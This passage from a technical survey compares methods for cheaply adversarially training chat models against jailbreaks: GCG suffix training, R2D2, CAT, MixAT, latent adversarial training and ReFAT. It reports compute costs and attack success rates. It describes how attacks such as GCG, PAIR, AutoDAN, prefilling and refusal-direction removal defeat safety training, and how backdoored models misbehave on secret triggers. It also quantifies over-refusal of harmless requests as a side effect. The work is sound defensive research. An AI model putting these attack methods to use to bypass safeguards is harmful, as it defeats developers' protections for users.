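Training on 5-token suffixes protects Vicuna-13B fairly well against short suffixes but badly against long ones, as the theory predicts. With 20 tokens, twice the square root of 100, the attack's success rate hardly depends on its length. On Llama-3-8B the rate falls as the attack gets longer, though with 100 requests a difference of a few points could be chance. The results are stronger evidence for training on 20 or 30 tokens than for an exact square-root law.

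Using the same number of search steps for every suffix length may have made training on short suffixes look better than it is. GCG changes one token per step, so 150 steps allow 30 changes per token in a 5-token suffix but only 3 in a 50-token one. The long suffixes used in training may therefore have been weak attacks for their length. The 120-token test suffixes got only about four changes per token, so an attacker who searched for longer might succeed more often than the table shows.

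Protection against other kinds of attack was uneven. On Vicuna-7B, training on 20 tokens cut PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42%, but training on 50 tokens cut it only to 55%, so longer suffixes didn't help. The success rate of DeepInception, which wraps the request in a role-play, fell from 76% to zero. Against BEAST, the link with the ratio was statistically significant on only some of the models. The link appeared when the researchers trained two models on BEAST attacks instead of GCG, so it isn't specific to GCG. Adversarial training made the models less useful, but judges still rated them about level with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, or better.

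Shorter suffixes saved a moderate amount of training time. Training took 18 to 20 hours with 50-token suffixes and 12 to 14 hours with 20-token ones, about a third less on every model. Even 5-token suffixes only halved the time, because each run of the model also has to process the request and the reply. On Vicuna-7B, each extra token added about 0.23 hours. If that trend continued, 100-token suffixes would take about 32 hours, and training on 20-token suffixes instead would save a little over half of that. Fu and colleagues expect shorter suffixes to save memory as well, but they measured only time.

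### How much search is left

The table below compares how much search these methods use, calculated from their published settings. A run is one forward pass on one candidate.

| Method | Runs in total | Attacked training examples | Runs per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GCG search every time | depends on the number of examples | any number | 256,000 |
| Short-suffix training | 9.6 million | 1,000 | 9,600 |
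| R2D2 | 10.2 million | 4,000 | about 2,600 |
| Pool ranked by loss and recency, five rounds | 5.3 million | 2,800 | about 1,900 |

Fu and colleagues search from scratch for each example, so they get a quarter as many examples as R2D2 from about the same number of runs. A defender could combine a pool, which reduces the number of runs, with a short suffix, which reduces the compute each run needs.

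Reuse and early stopping together cut the search by a factor of about 100, though the gain in efficiency is smaller if the finished models are easier to attack. Search still uses by far the most compute. In the earlier worked example, 1,900 runs take an estimated 630 training updates' worth of compute, compared with 6.7 updates' worth for ten continuous attack steps.

### Free and fast training of image classifiers

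R2D2's pool builds on a method from computer vision. Ordinary adversarial training with K steps of PGD needs K gradient computations for the attack and one more to update the network. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same backward pass to compute the gradients for the weights and the image, with almost no extra computation. This "free" training uses the weight gradients to update the network and the image gradient to improve the attack.

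Each backward pass allows only one attack step, so the program trains on the same batch of images several times in a row to give the attack more steps. It makes fewer passes through the data to keep the total number of updates the same. When it moves to a new batch, it starts the attack from the changes it made to the previous batch.

On CIFAR-10, with each batch repeated eight times, free training took 785 minutes and the network classified 46.3% of attacked images correctly. Training with seven steps of PGD took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.5%. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and reached 0%. Free training was slightly less accurate than PGD on unaltered images, at 86.0% compared with 87.3%. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), but in *Fast AdvProp* (2022), simply recycling the gradients made training unstable.

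"Fast" training again computes the attack separately, but in only one step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that this works if the step starts from a random change to the image instead of from the original. Researchers had previously dismissed one-step training because the networks failed against attacks with more steps. Fast training took 6.3 minutes to produce a CIFAR-10 network that classified 45% of attacked images correctly, compared with 17.4 minutes for free training and 17.5 for PGD.

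All three of those times come from runs that used general techniques for faster training, mainly half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The original PGD code, which used a different network, took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. The general techniques therefore saved far more time than weakening the attack did, with much less risk.

The risk with fast training is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses all its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack it trains on. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, a network trained with a random start classified 44% of attacked images correctly, compared with 0% without the random start and 0% with a random start and a step twice as large. Accuracy on unaltered images was 85% or 86% in all three cases, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed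 the failure.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to a narrow set of attacks. A one-step attack from the original image changes each pixel by the full permitted amount or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. They recommend regularly running a multi-step attack on a few training images and stopping training when accuracy drops. This only partly fixed the two failed networks, which reached about 40% accuracy on attacked images and 71% on unaltered ones.

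*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before catastrophic overfitting, a few one-step attacks start to lower the loss instead of raising it. According to the thesis, penalising these cases during training prevents the collapse and adds almost no compute. Catastrophic overfitting is still a concern for newer methods, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain one-step training as a baseline for judging how well other methods avoid it.

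### What carries over to language models

*HarmBench* credits Shafahi and colleagues for the idea behind its stored attacks, so R2D2 is a clear case of free training applied to language models. R2D2 adopted the practice of starting each search from an earlier result. The other half of the method, recycling the gradient, would save little compute in a token search, because computing GCG's gradient takes only about 2% of the FLOPs when each step tests 128 candidates.

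Testing every candidate probably also gives some protection against the kind of collapse seen in fast training, because the measured losses show when the gradient has become misleading. One-step image attacks don't include this check. A language model could still overfit to weak text attacks in other ways, so it makes sense to test it with longer searches than those used in training, as Howe et al. and Fu et al. did.

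## Attacking the embeddings instead of the text

Even with a pool of stored attacks, a defender who trains on text needs about 1,900 model runs for each attacked example. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) needs ten gradient steps per example, because it changes the embeddings instead of the tokens. Researchers had earlier trained models such as BERT on changed embeddings, mostly to improve their accuracy on new data. Xhonneux and colleagues adapted the idea to chatbots in 2024, and several later methods keep their attack but change other parts of the training.

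### One update of CAT

Each update uses a batch of 64 examples: 8 harmful requests and 56 ordinary conversations. Every harmful request comes with a harmful reply that the model should avoid and a fixed safe reply, "Sorry, I can't do that." The program handles each harmful request in three stages:

1. It converts the request into embeddings and adds a small vector to each one. Together these vectors form the attack, δ.
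2. It calculates which change to δ would make the harmful reply more likely, takes a step in that direction, and shrinks any vector longer than a set limit, ε. It does this ten times.
3. It holds δ fixed and updates the model so that, under this attack, the safe reply becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely.

The ordinary conversations go through without an attack, and the program trains the model to keep giving its usual kind of answer. The full loss is

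L = −½ log p(s | x + δ) + ½ log p(h | x + δ) − log p(r | u)

where x is the harmful request, s the safe reply, h the harmful reply, u an ordinary request and r a good reply to it. The first term pushes the model towards refusal, the second pushes it away from the harmful reply, and the third preserves its usefulness.

The second term can fall without limit, since the harmful reply can always become less likely. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs. For instance, once log p(h | x + δ) falls below −5, reducing it further has almost no effect on the loss.

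Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It builds on identity preference optimisation, a way of training a model on pairs of better and worse replies. CAPO measures how far training has moved the model towards the safe reply and away from the harmful one:

g = log [p(s | x + δ) / p₀(s | x)] − log [p(h | x + δ) / p₀(h | x)]

Here p₀ is the probability under the original model, without an attack. Training minimises (g − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant the developer chooses. With β = 0.25 the target for g is 2, and overshooting it raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount. This keeps the model close to its original behaviour without a separate term for usefulness.

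### How much compute CAT saves

Xhonneux and colleagues compared their methods with R2D2 by counting forward and backward passes.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165.6 million | 234,000 | 553,000 |
| Time per update on one A100 | 1,568 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The advertised 299-fold reduction in passes relative to R2D2 is for CAPO. By the same count, CAT uses about 708 times fewer passes than R2D2.

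Both factors probably overstate the practical saving. At 1,568 seconds per update, 2,000 updates would take one A100 about 870 hours, but the R2D2 run described in *HarmBench* took 128 GPU-hours.

The measured saving in GPU-hours is much smaller than 299-fold. In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with CAT on two A100s in 6 hours and 40 minutes, or 13.3 GPU-hours. They put the rental cost at $20, compared with $192 for R2D2. A tenfold saving is still large, and it makes CAT affordable for a defender with one or two rented GPUs.

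Ten attack steps may also be more than necessary. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with CAPO and a single step, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 points for ten steps. By their formula, using a single step cuts CAPO's passes to a quarter but CAT's only to about half, because nearly half of CAT's passes are used for the update and the ordinary conversations. They tested the one-step version only against GCG and on one small model, so their results don't rule out the sudden collapses that one-step training can cause in image classifiers.

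### The first results

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using LoRA and storing the weights at 4 bits each to save memory. They attacked each model with 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the attack success rate. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used AutoDAN, which evolves long written jailbreaks. The table gives results for four of the models, including MT-Bench scores out of 10 and the share of 40 harmless requests each model answered.

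| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.8 | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.6 | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.6 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.1 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.4 | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.5 | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.7 | 100% |
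| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.8 | 100% |
| | CAPO | 20% | 0% | 7.5% | 5.3 | 64% |
| Llama 2 7B | original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.3 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 | 95% |

CAT protected every model well against GCG, even though it never trained them on adversarial suffixes. But PAIR succeeded as often as before CAT on Phi-3-Mini and nearly as often on Mistral. CAPO did much better against PAIR, though on Mistral this may partly be because the model had come to refuse more readily.

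On the fifth model, Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT. For the R2D2 model, the paper gives PAIR's success rate as 40% in the text and 60% in the results table. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, while the CAT version answered nearly all of them.

### Why protection carries over to text

It isn't obvious why CAT protects models against text attacks, since its training doesn't cover everything a text attacker might send. For the 7-billion-parameter models, ε was between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of an embedding, and swapping a token for an unrelated one probably moves its embedding much further than that. A suffix also adds new tokens, which CAT never does.

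Two experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that the robustness comes from the attacks used in training. When they trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but without an attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request out of 40. They also trained versions of Gemma with different settings and measured how unlikely the harmful reply remained after a continuous attack and after GCG. The two measurements were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99), but the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only about four data points, so this is weak evidence that a continuous attack can stand in for GCG when testing a model.

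*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It starts from the simplified transformer that Fu and colleagues had used to study short suffixes. This model is given N solved regression problems and has to answer one more. Fu and Wang add a matrix W that turns each problem into an embedding, much as a chatbot's embedding matrix does with tokens. During training, the attacker can shift every embedding by up to ε. At test time, the attacker can change only the original inputs, shifting the last M problems by up to ρ each. As in CAT, the model is therefore trained on one kind of attack and tested on another.

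The result depends on the singular values of W, written σ₁ to σ_d, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where σ_min is the smallest singular value. A larger ε makes the denominator larger and so the limit on the error lower. If every singular value is 1, for example, raising ε from 1 to 2 cuts the first term by a factor of 8.5. In this simple system, then, training on shifted embeddings does guarantee some protection against changes to the input.

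The last term, O(1), doesn't shrink as ε grows. In the proof it is the average squared size of the correct answer, which is roughly the error of a model that always answers zero. The formula for the trained model's predictions shows why, since they shrink towards zero as ε increases with W held fixed. An attacker can't mislead a model that ignores its prompt, but such a model is useless, like a chatbot that refuses everything.

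The proof relies on the same main simplifications as the one for short suffixes, and it also requires that the embeddings have no more entries than the inputs. A real model would meet this requirement if each token were written as a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, but the inputs in the proof are random numbers, not tokens. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the error, and reducing that limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The theorem helps explain why CAT works, but it can't be used to predict how well CAT will protect any particular chatbot.

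### Evening out the embedding matrix

The bound suggests a way to improve CAT. Very large singular values increase the numerator and a very small one reduces the denominator, so a robust model should have singular values that are close together. Fu and Wang add a term to CAT's loss that pulls them towards their average σ̄:

β · [(σ₁ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)²]

Fu and Wang call the result embedding-regularized continuous adversarial training, or ER-CAT. LoRA has to include the embedding layer, since otherwise the embedding matrix couldn't change. In their experiments the singular values moved closer together, though they concede the effect may be too small.

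The experiments compared CAT and ER-CAT on six models, with ε = 0.05 and 60 updates of 8 attacked requests each. Harmfulness is measured as the average share of harmful replies, with five replies collected for each jailbreak. Usefulness is measured as the share of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the model's reply to one from Davinci003, after correcting for length.

| Model | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Preferred, original | Preferred, CAT | Preferred, ER-CAT |
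|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 85% | 13% | 16% | 8% | 16% | 77% | 37% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 7% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 91% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 24% | 16% | 13% | 5% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 4% | 86% | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 21% | 17% | 15% | 14% | 91% | 77% | 74% |
| Gemma 2B | 42% | 18% | 16% | 4% | 4% | 64% | 42% | 40% |

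ER-CAT left Vicuna and Mistral much more useful than CAT did, but somewhat easier to attack. On Llama 2, it improved robustness against both attacks with almost no loss of usefulness. It made Llama 3.1 considerably less useful and, at most, slightly more robust to GCG and PAIR, while the success rate of BEAST rose from 4.4% to 9%. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off overall, which seems fair for three or four of the six models.

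It is less clear that the new regularisation term caused ER-CAT's results. Fu and Wang weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and the lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. They also varied β between 0.2 and 1 on two models and were surprised to find that it made little difference. A run with the lower weight and no regulariser would separate the two effects, but they don't report one.

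ER-CAT at least takes little extra time to try. CAT took between 336 and 988 seconds per model, and ER-CAT's extra term added between 87 and 203 seconds. The increase was 9% for Vicuna and 36% for Gemma, the smallest model.

### Adding rewritten requests

CAT's attacks stay close to the original wording, while PAIR and similar methods replace the wording altogether. Dékány and colleagues designed MixAT to cover both. Before half of the updates, on average, a language model rewrites the harmful requests using persuasion strategies drawn at random from a list of 40. The program then runs CAT's ten-step attack on the embeddings of the rewritten request. In the other updates it attacks the original request as usual. The permitted attacks become

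{ x′ + δ : x′ is a rewriting of x, and δ is no longer than ε }

so the continuous search starts from a point that is already a jailbreak. The rewriting needs no gradient search and costs less than a dollar per run.

Dékány and colleagues tested the result with plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, and counted a request as successful if any of the seven versions worked. This worst-case success rate is a much harder test than an average, and closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that robust models often refuse by mistake.

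| Model | Training | Worst-case success | GCG alone | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | original | 100% | 85% | 99% | none |
| | R2D2 | 77.5% | 0% | 34% | $192 |
| | CAT | 67.5% | 12.5% | 50% | $20 |
| | MixAT | 15% | 12.5% | 74% | $11 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 7.5% | 2.5% | 56% | $80 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 82.5% | 7.5% | 48% | $32 |
| | MixAT | 25% | 22.5% | 40% | $22 |
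| | MixAT with GCG | 15% | 2.5% | 48% | $64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 92.5% | 5% | 52% | $57 |
| | MixAT | 15% | 5% | 40% | $30 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2.5% | 47% | $243 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 82.5% | 12.5% | 42% | $113 |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 7.5% | 47% | $53 |

CAT looks far weaker here than it did in 2024, and nearly all of its failures come from rewritten requests. PAIR, which rewrites requests, succeeded between 55% and 72.5% of the time on these four models, while AutoDAN never succeeded. MixAT reduced PAIR's success rate to 7.5% or less, although it had trained on a different kind of rewriting.

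MixAT also took less time than CAT, 4 hours on two A100s for Zephyr, but only because it ran for 300 updates instead of 760. Each update took about 50% longer than CAT's. The shorter schedule doesn't explain the gain in robustness, since attacks on Zephyr after a shortened run of CAT had a worst-case success rate of 75%.

Training on rewritten requests alone didn't work either. It nearly eliminated attacks that use the same rewriting method, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time on Zephyr, and the worst case was 77.5%. Another variant used either rewritten text or a continuous attack in each update, but never stacked the two. Its worst case was 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3, so most of the benefit comes from training on both kinds of attack, and stacking them adds a little more.

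A defender could save more compute by generating all the attacks once, on the original model, and training on the stored copies, but when Dékány and colleagues tried this, the worst-case rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3. Stale attacks seem to be as much of a problem here as in a pool of text attacks, and continuous attacks take so little compute to generate that there is less reason to reuse old ones.

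MixAT's remaining weakness is GCG. Against that attack, it did no better than CAT on Zephyr and worse on Llama 3. Adding GCG suffixes to 10% of the training examples, with searches of 100 steps, mostly fixed this. But even this small share of text search raised Zephyr's training time on the same processor from about 2 hours to 16.

MixAT works less well on some models. On Mistral 7B its worst-case rate was still 52.5%, compared with 95% for CAT. Moderate differences could also be due to chance, since the tests used 40 requests. Three attacks on the same CAT model gave worst-case rates of 70%, 40% and 55%. MixAT's rates varied less, from 12.5% to 17.5%, and on 240 requests without GCG its worst-case rate was 6.7%, compared with 56.2% for CAT. MixAT's advantage over CAT is therefore well supported. The best share of requests to rewrite is less certain, because shares from 10% to 100% gave worst-case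 rates between 5% and 22.5% with no clear trend.

### What the defender gives up

Over-refusal is the most visible drawback. CAT did well on the 40 harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote, such as one asking how to kill a Linux process, but on the larger XSTest set, models refused about half of the requests they should answer. Common benchmarks can miss this problem. Developers usually run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, without the markers that indicate a chat, and a model trained to refuse in chats may then behave normally. With the markers, Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions after CAT and 308 after R2D2, compared with none before training.

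The amount of over-refusal is also hard to predict. Three runs of MixAT with identical settings produced Zephyr models that answered 63%, 74% and 88% of XSTest, though all three had a worst-case attack success rate of 12.5%. If a run takes only a few hours, it makes sense to do several and keep the most helpful model. Dékány and colleagues also found a way to adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness without retraining. LoRA stores its changes separately from the original weights, so a developer can multiply the changes by a constant. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, and values above 1 made the model refuse too much.

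The size of the perturbation, ε, needs more careful tuning. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied ε over an eightfold range, the resulting versions of Gemma ranged from one that was highly robust but couldn't answer any MMLU question to one that was nearly as accurate as the original but had almost no resistance to GCG. Fu and Wang likewise found that Vicuna's usefulness fell quickly under CAT as ε rose towards 0.1, and much more slowly under ER-CAT. The cut-offs also matter. Judges preferred CAT-trained Vicuna to Davinci003 24% of the time with the original cut-offs and 37% with looser ones, although the original values worked better on Llama 3.1. A defender should expect to need several trial runs per model, which reduces the tenfold saving.

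Published success rates can hide gaps in protection that depend on how the attacker behaves. Against CAT-trained Vicuna, 13% of replies to GCG attacks were harmful on average, but for 31% of requests at least one reply in five was harmful. PAIR also looks much weaker in Fu and Wang's tests than in Dékány and colleagues' tests for *MixAT*, possibly because Fu and Wang refined each request up to ten times in a single sequence, while Dékány and colleagues ran 20 sequences of three attempts each.

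Other gaps depend on how the defender runs the model. Dékány and colleagues trained and tested a CAT model at 4 bits, and the worst-case attack success rate was 67.5%. When they trained and tested it without this compression, the rate was 90%. A developer who trains a compressed model to save memory should therefore test the version that users will get.

None of this protects a model against an attacker who can edit the embeddings directly. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the continuous attack, it broke every model they tried. Users of a chat service can't edit the embeddings because they can send only text, but anyone who downloads the weights can.

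## Attacking the model's hidden states

CAT changes the embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the same kind of change to the hidden states, the vectors each layer passes to the next. A gradient search over hidden states takes about as much compute as one over embeddings, so LAT alone doesn't save much more than CAT does. Further savings come from refusal feature adversarial training, which needs almost no search, and from a method published in October 2026 that searches for 64 attacks at once.

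### Splitting the model in two

LAT treats a model as two functions joined end to end. The function f consists of the layers up to a chosen point, and turns a request x into hidden states, one vector per token. The function g consists of the remaining layers, and turns those hidden states into probabilities for the reply. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, no larger than a limit ε, to the hidden states. The developer then adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average of

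L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

where y is the reply the model should give. The later layers therefore have to produce a good reply from damaged hidden states.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that models represent concepts more abstractly in their hidden states than in their inputs. They hope that training against attacks on the hidden states removes the cause of a harmful behaviour, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often only suppresses the behaviour.

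Splitting the model can also shorten the search. The attack doesn't change f(x), so the program can compute it once and rerun only the layers after the split. If the split is halfway through the model, each attack step takes about 2NT FLOPs instead of 4NT. Sheshadri and colleagues couldn't reuse f(x) this way in their jailbreak experiments, because they attacked the embeddings as well.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

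An untargeted attack pushes the model away from the good reply y:

max over δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

A targeted attack pushes the model towards a particular bad reply ỹ:

min over δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

An untargeted attack can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, which is useless to someone who wants harmful instructions. A targeted attack avoids this problem, but the developer needs a harmful reply for every request in the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues generated these replies with Zephyr 7B, a model trained to be helpful.

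Their targeted version combines both aims. With s for the safe reply and h for the harmful one, the attacker minimises

−log p(h | x, δ) − log(1 − p(s | x, δ))

and the developer minimises the same expression with s and h swapped. As in CAT, a further term keeps the model useful, either by training it on ordinary conversations or by penalising it for departing from the original model's predictions on them. The penalty generally worked better.

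Training Llama 3 8B against untargeted attacks damaged its general performance less than training against targeted ones, and gave similar or slightly weaker protection against most jailbreaks. It gave much weaker protection against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. A developer who has no harmful replies to train on could still use untargeted LAT, but would need another defence against those two attacks.

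### The 2024 comparison with R2D2

Sheshadri and colleagues started from refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on pairs of safe and harmful replies without any attack. They then added either R2D2, attacks on the embeddings alone, or attacks on both the embeddings and four layers. For Llama 2 7B, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit on the attack. The table gives attack success rates, then MMLU accuracy, MT-Bench scores out of 10, the share of harmless requests answered, and the number of forward and backward passes relative to refusal training. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of harmful replies, and here it also includes a GCG search.

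| Model | Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU | MT-Bench | Answered | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | original | 17.7% | 27.7% | 16.8% | 20.8% | 46.4% | 6.3 | 97.6% | none |
| | refusal training | 12.2% | 10.6% | 21.0% | 10.2% | 45.6% | 6.3 | 93.6% | 1 |
| | with R2D2 | 6.5% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 44.1% | 5.7 | 93.8% | 6,558 |
| | with embedding attacks | 3.0% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0% | 44.8% | 6.2 | 94.4% | 9 |
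| | with embedding attacks and LAT | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0% | 45.4% | 5.9 | 96.2% | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | original | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% | 8.4 | 100% | none |
| | refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% | 8.4 | 100% | 1 |
| | with embedding attacks and LAT | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 61.3% | 8.3 | 99.8% | 9 |

Compared with R2D2, LAT protected Llama 2 as well or better against every attack shown and kept the model more useful. Most of the benefit came from attacking the embeddings. Attacking the four layers as well lowered GCG's success rate from 1.9% to 0.7%. It made smaller relative differences to the other attacks, some of them within the variation between the three training runs, and it lowered the MT-Bench score. The additional attacks needed no extra passes, because a backward pass that reaches the embeddings already produces the gradients for every layer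 on the way.

Plain refusal training kept more of Llama 3's usefulness than LAT did on all three measures. The largest loss from LAT was 2.6 percentage points, on MMLU. On Llama 2, refusal training also did better on MT-Bench, but the LAT model answered more harmless requests.

The success rates depend heavily on the automatic grader. Those in the table come from StrongREJECT's grader, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the replies it marked as harmful were harmless. HarmBench's grader marked even more replies as harmful. By its count, PAIR succeeded 17.7% of the time against the Llama 2 model trained with embedding attacks, compared with 3.0% in the table. Both graders ranked the methods similarly, so the ranking is more reliable than any single rate.

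### Why 700 times fewer passes saved 36 times the GPU-hours

LAT used about 729 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The GPU-hour figure already accounts for R2D2 running on eight processors and LAT on one.

The mix of forward and backward passes explains little of the twentyfold gap. Nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which take 2NT FLOPs each. LAT uses roughly equal numbers of forward and backward passes, which average between 2NT and 3NT FLOPs, so the average compute per pass differs by a factor of 1.5 at most.

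Batching probably explains much more. Sheshadri and colleagues counted every pass separately, even when the processor ran many together. GCG's candidates can run in large batches, while LAT's attack steps have to run in sequence, and each may not use the processor's full capacity. Loading data and updating the model also take up a larger share of a short run.

The 36-fold figure is more useful to a defender who rents GPUs. Every run finished within 12 hours, so R2D2 took at most 96 GPU-hours and LAT at most about 2.7. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a LAT run would cost less than $6, though trial runs would add to this. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results depended on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size, and that training could become unstable.

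### Failures that no one can find in text

Hidden-state attacks have a clearer advantage when the defender doesn't know what text causes the failure. One example is a backdoor, where someone tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves whenever a secret phrase appears. A text search would have to find that phrase or an equivalent. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned five backdoored models without using the secret phrases, then scored the models' replies to prompts that contained the phrases, with higher scores for more harmless replies. The average score was −9.3 for the original models, −6.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.9 after fine-tuning with latent adversarial training (LAT), which lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point.

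They also tested whether LAT could help remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Retraining on two examples recovered an average of 60% of the lost performance with LAT and 75% without it. So LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it evidently remained in the model.

### Replacing the search with one direction

Refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, makes the attack much cheaper by calculating it instead of searching for it. It builds on work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a single direction in the hidden states largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, estimate this direction at each layer as

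r = (average hidden state for harmful requests) − (average hidden state for harmless requests)

using the hidden state at the last token of the request. To simulate an attack, the program removes the part of each hidden state that lies along r:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The altered request then lacks the clearest sign that it is harmful, and training teaches the model to refuse it anyway.

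Yu and colleagues give several reasons to think this resembles a real jailbreak. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks on three models. Successful attacks moved the hidden states of harmful requests in roughly the opposite direction to r, much more consistently than chance. When they reset the component along r to its usual value for harmful requests, nearly all the attacks stopped working. The second result is stronger evidence because it shows that these attacks depended on changing that component.

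They also compared r with 99 random directions and found that r was close to the most damaging when it was taken from the last few layers. This is a weak test because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to do much harm, and a gradient search might find a far more damaging direction than r.

### The cost of ReFAT

Because the model changes during training, ReFAT recalculates r every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. With 32 examples per update, this adds half a forward pass per example. ReFAT needs no gradient search and applies the change during the forward pass that training already requires. It applies the change half the time so that the model also learns to refuse unaltered requests.

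The table gives the number of passes per training example that Yu and colleagues reported. The last column is an estimate for training with LoRA, where forward and backward passes each take about 2NT FLOPs.

| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | FLOPs relative to refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| CAT or LAT | 11 | 11 | 11 |
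| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 | about 1,290 |

Compared with ordinary refusal training, ReFAT uses about a quarter more compute, while CAT and LAT use 11 times as much. The paper reports that R2D2 needs 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT, but that ratio is correct only for forward passes. Counting forward and backward passes together, R2D2 needs about 1,030 times as many as ReFAT, and CAT and LAT need about nine times as many.

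ReFAT almost eliminates the inner loop, so the outer loop accounts for 80% of the FLOPs. A defender who uses ReFAT can therefore save little more compute by improving the attack.

### How well ReFAT protects three models

Yu and colleagues trained each model on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests and tested it on 400 others. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three graders. "Direction removed" means the attacker edits the hidden states directly, much as ReFAT does in training.

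| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Direction removed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| | refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 50.8% | 65.0% |
| | CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| | ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 85.6% | 58.9% |
| | refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
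| | CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| | ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 21.1% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 7B | original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 92.8% | 52.0% |
| | refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 44.2% | 52.4% |
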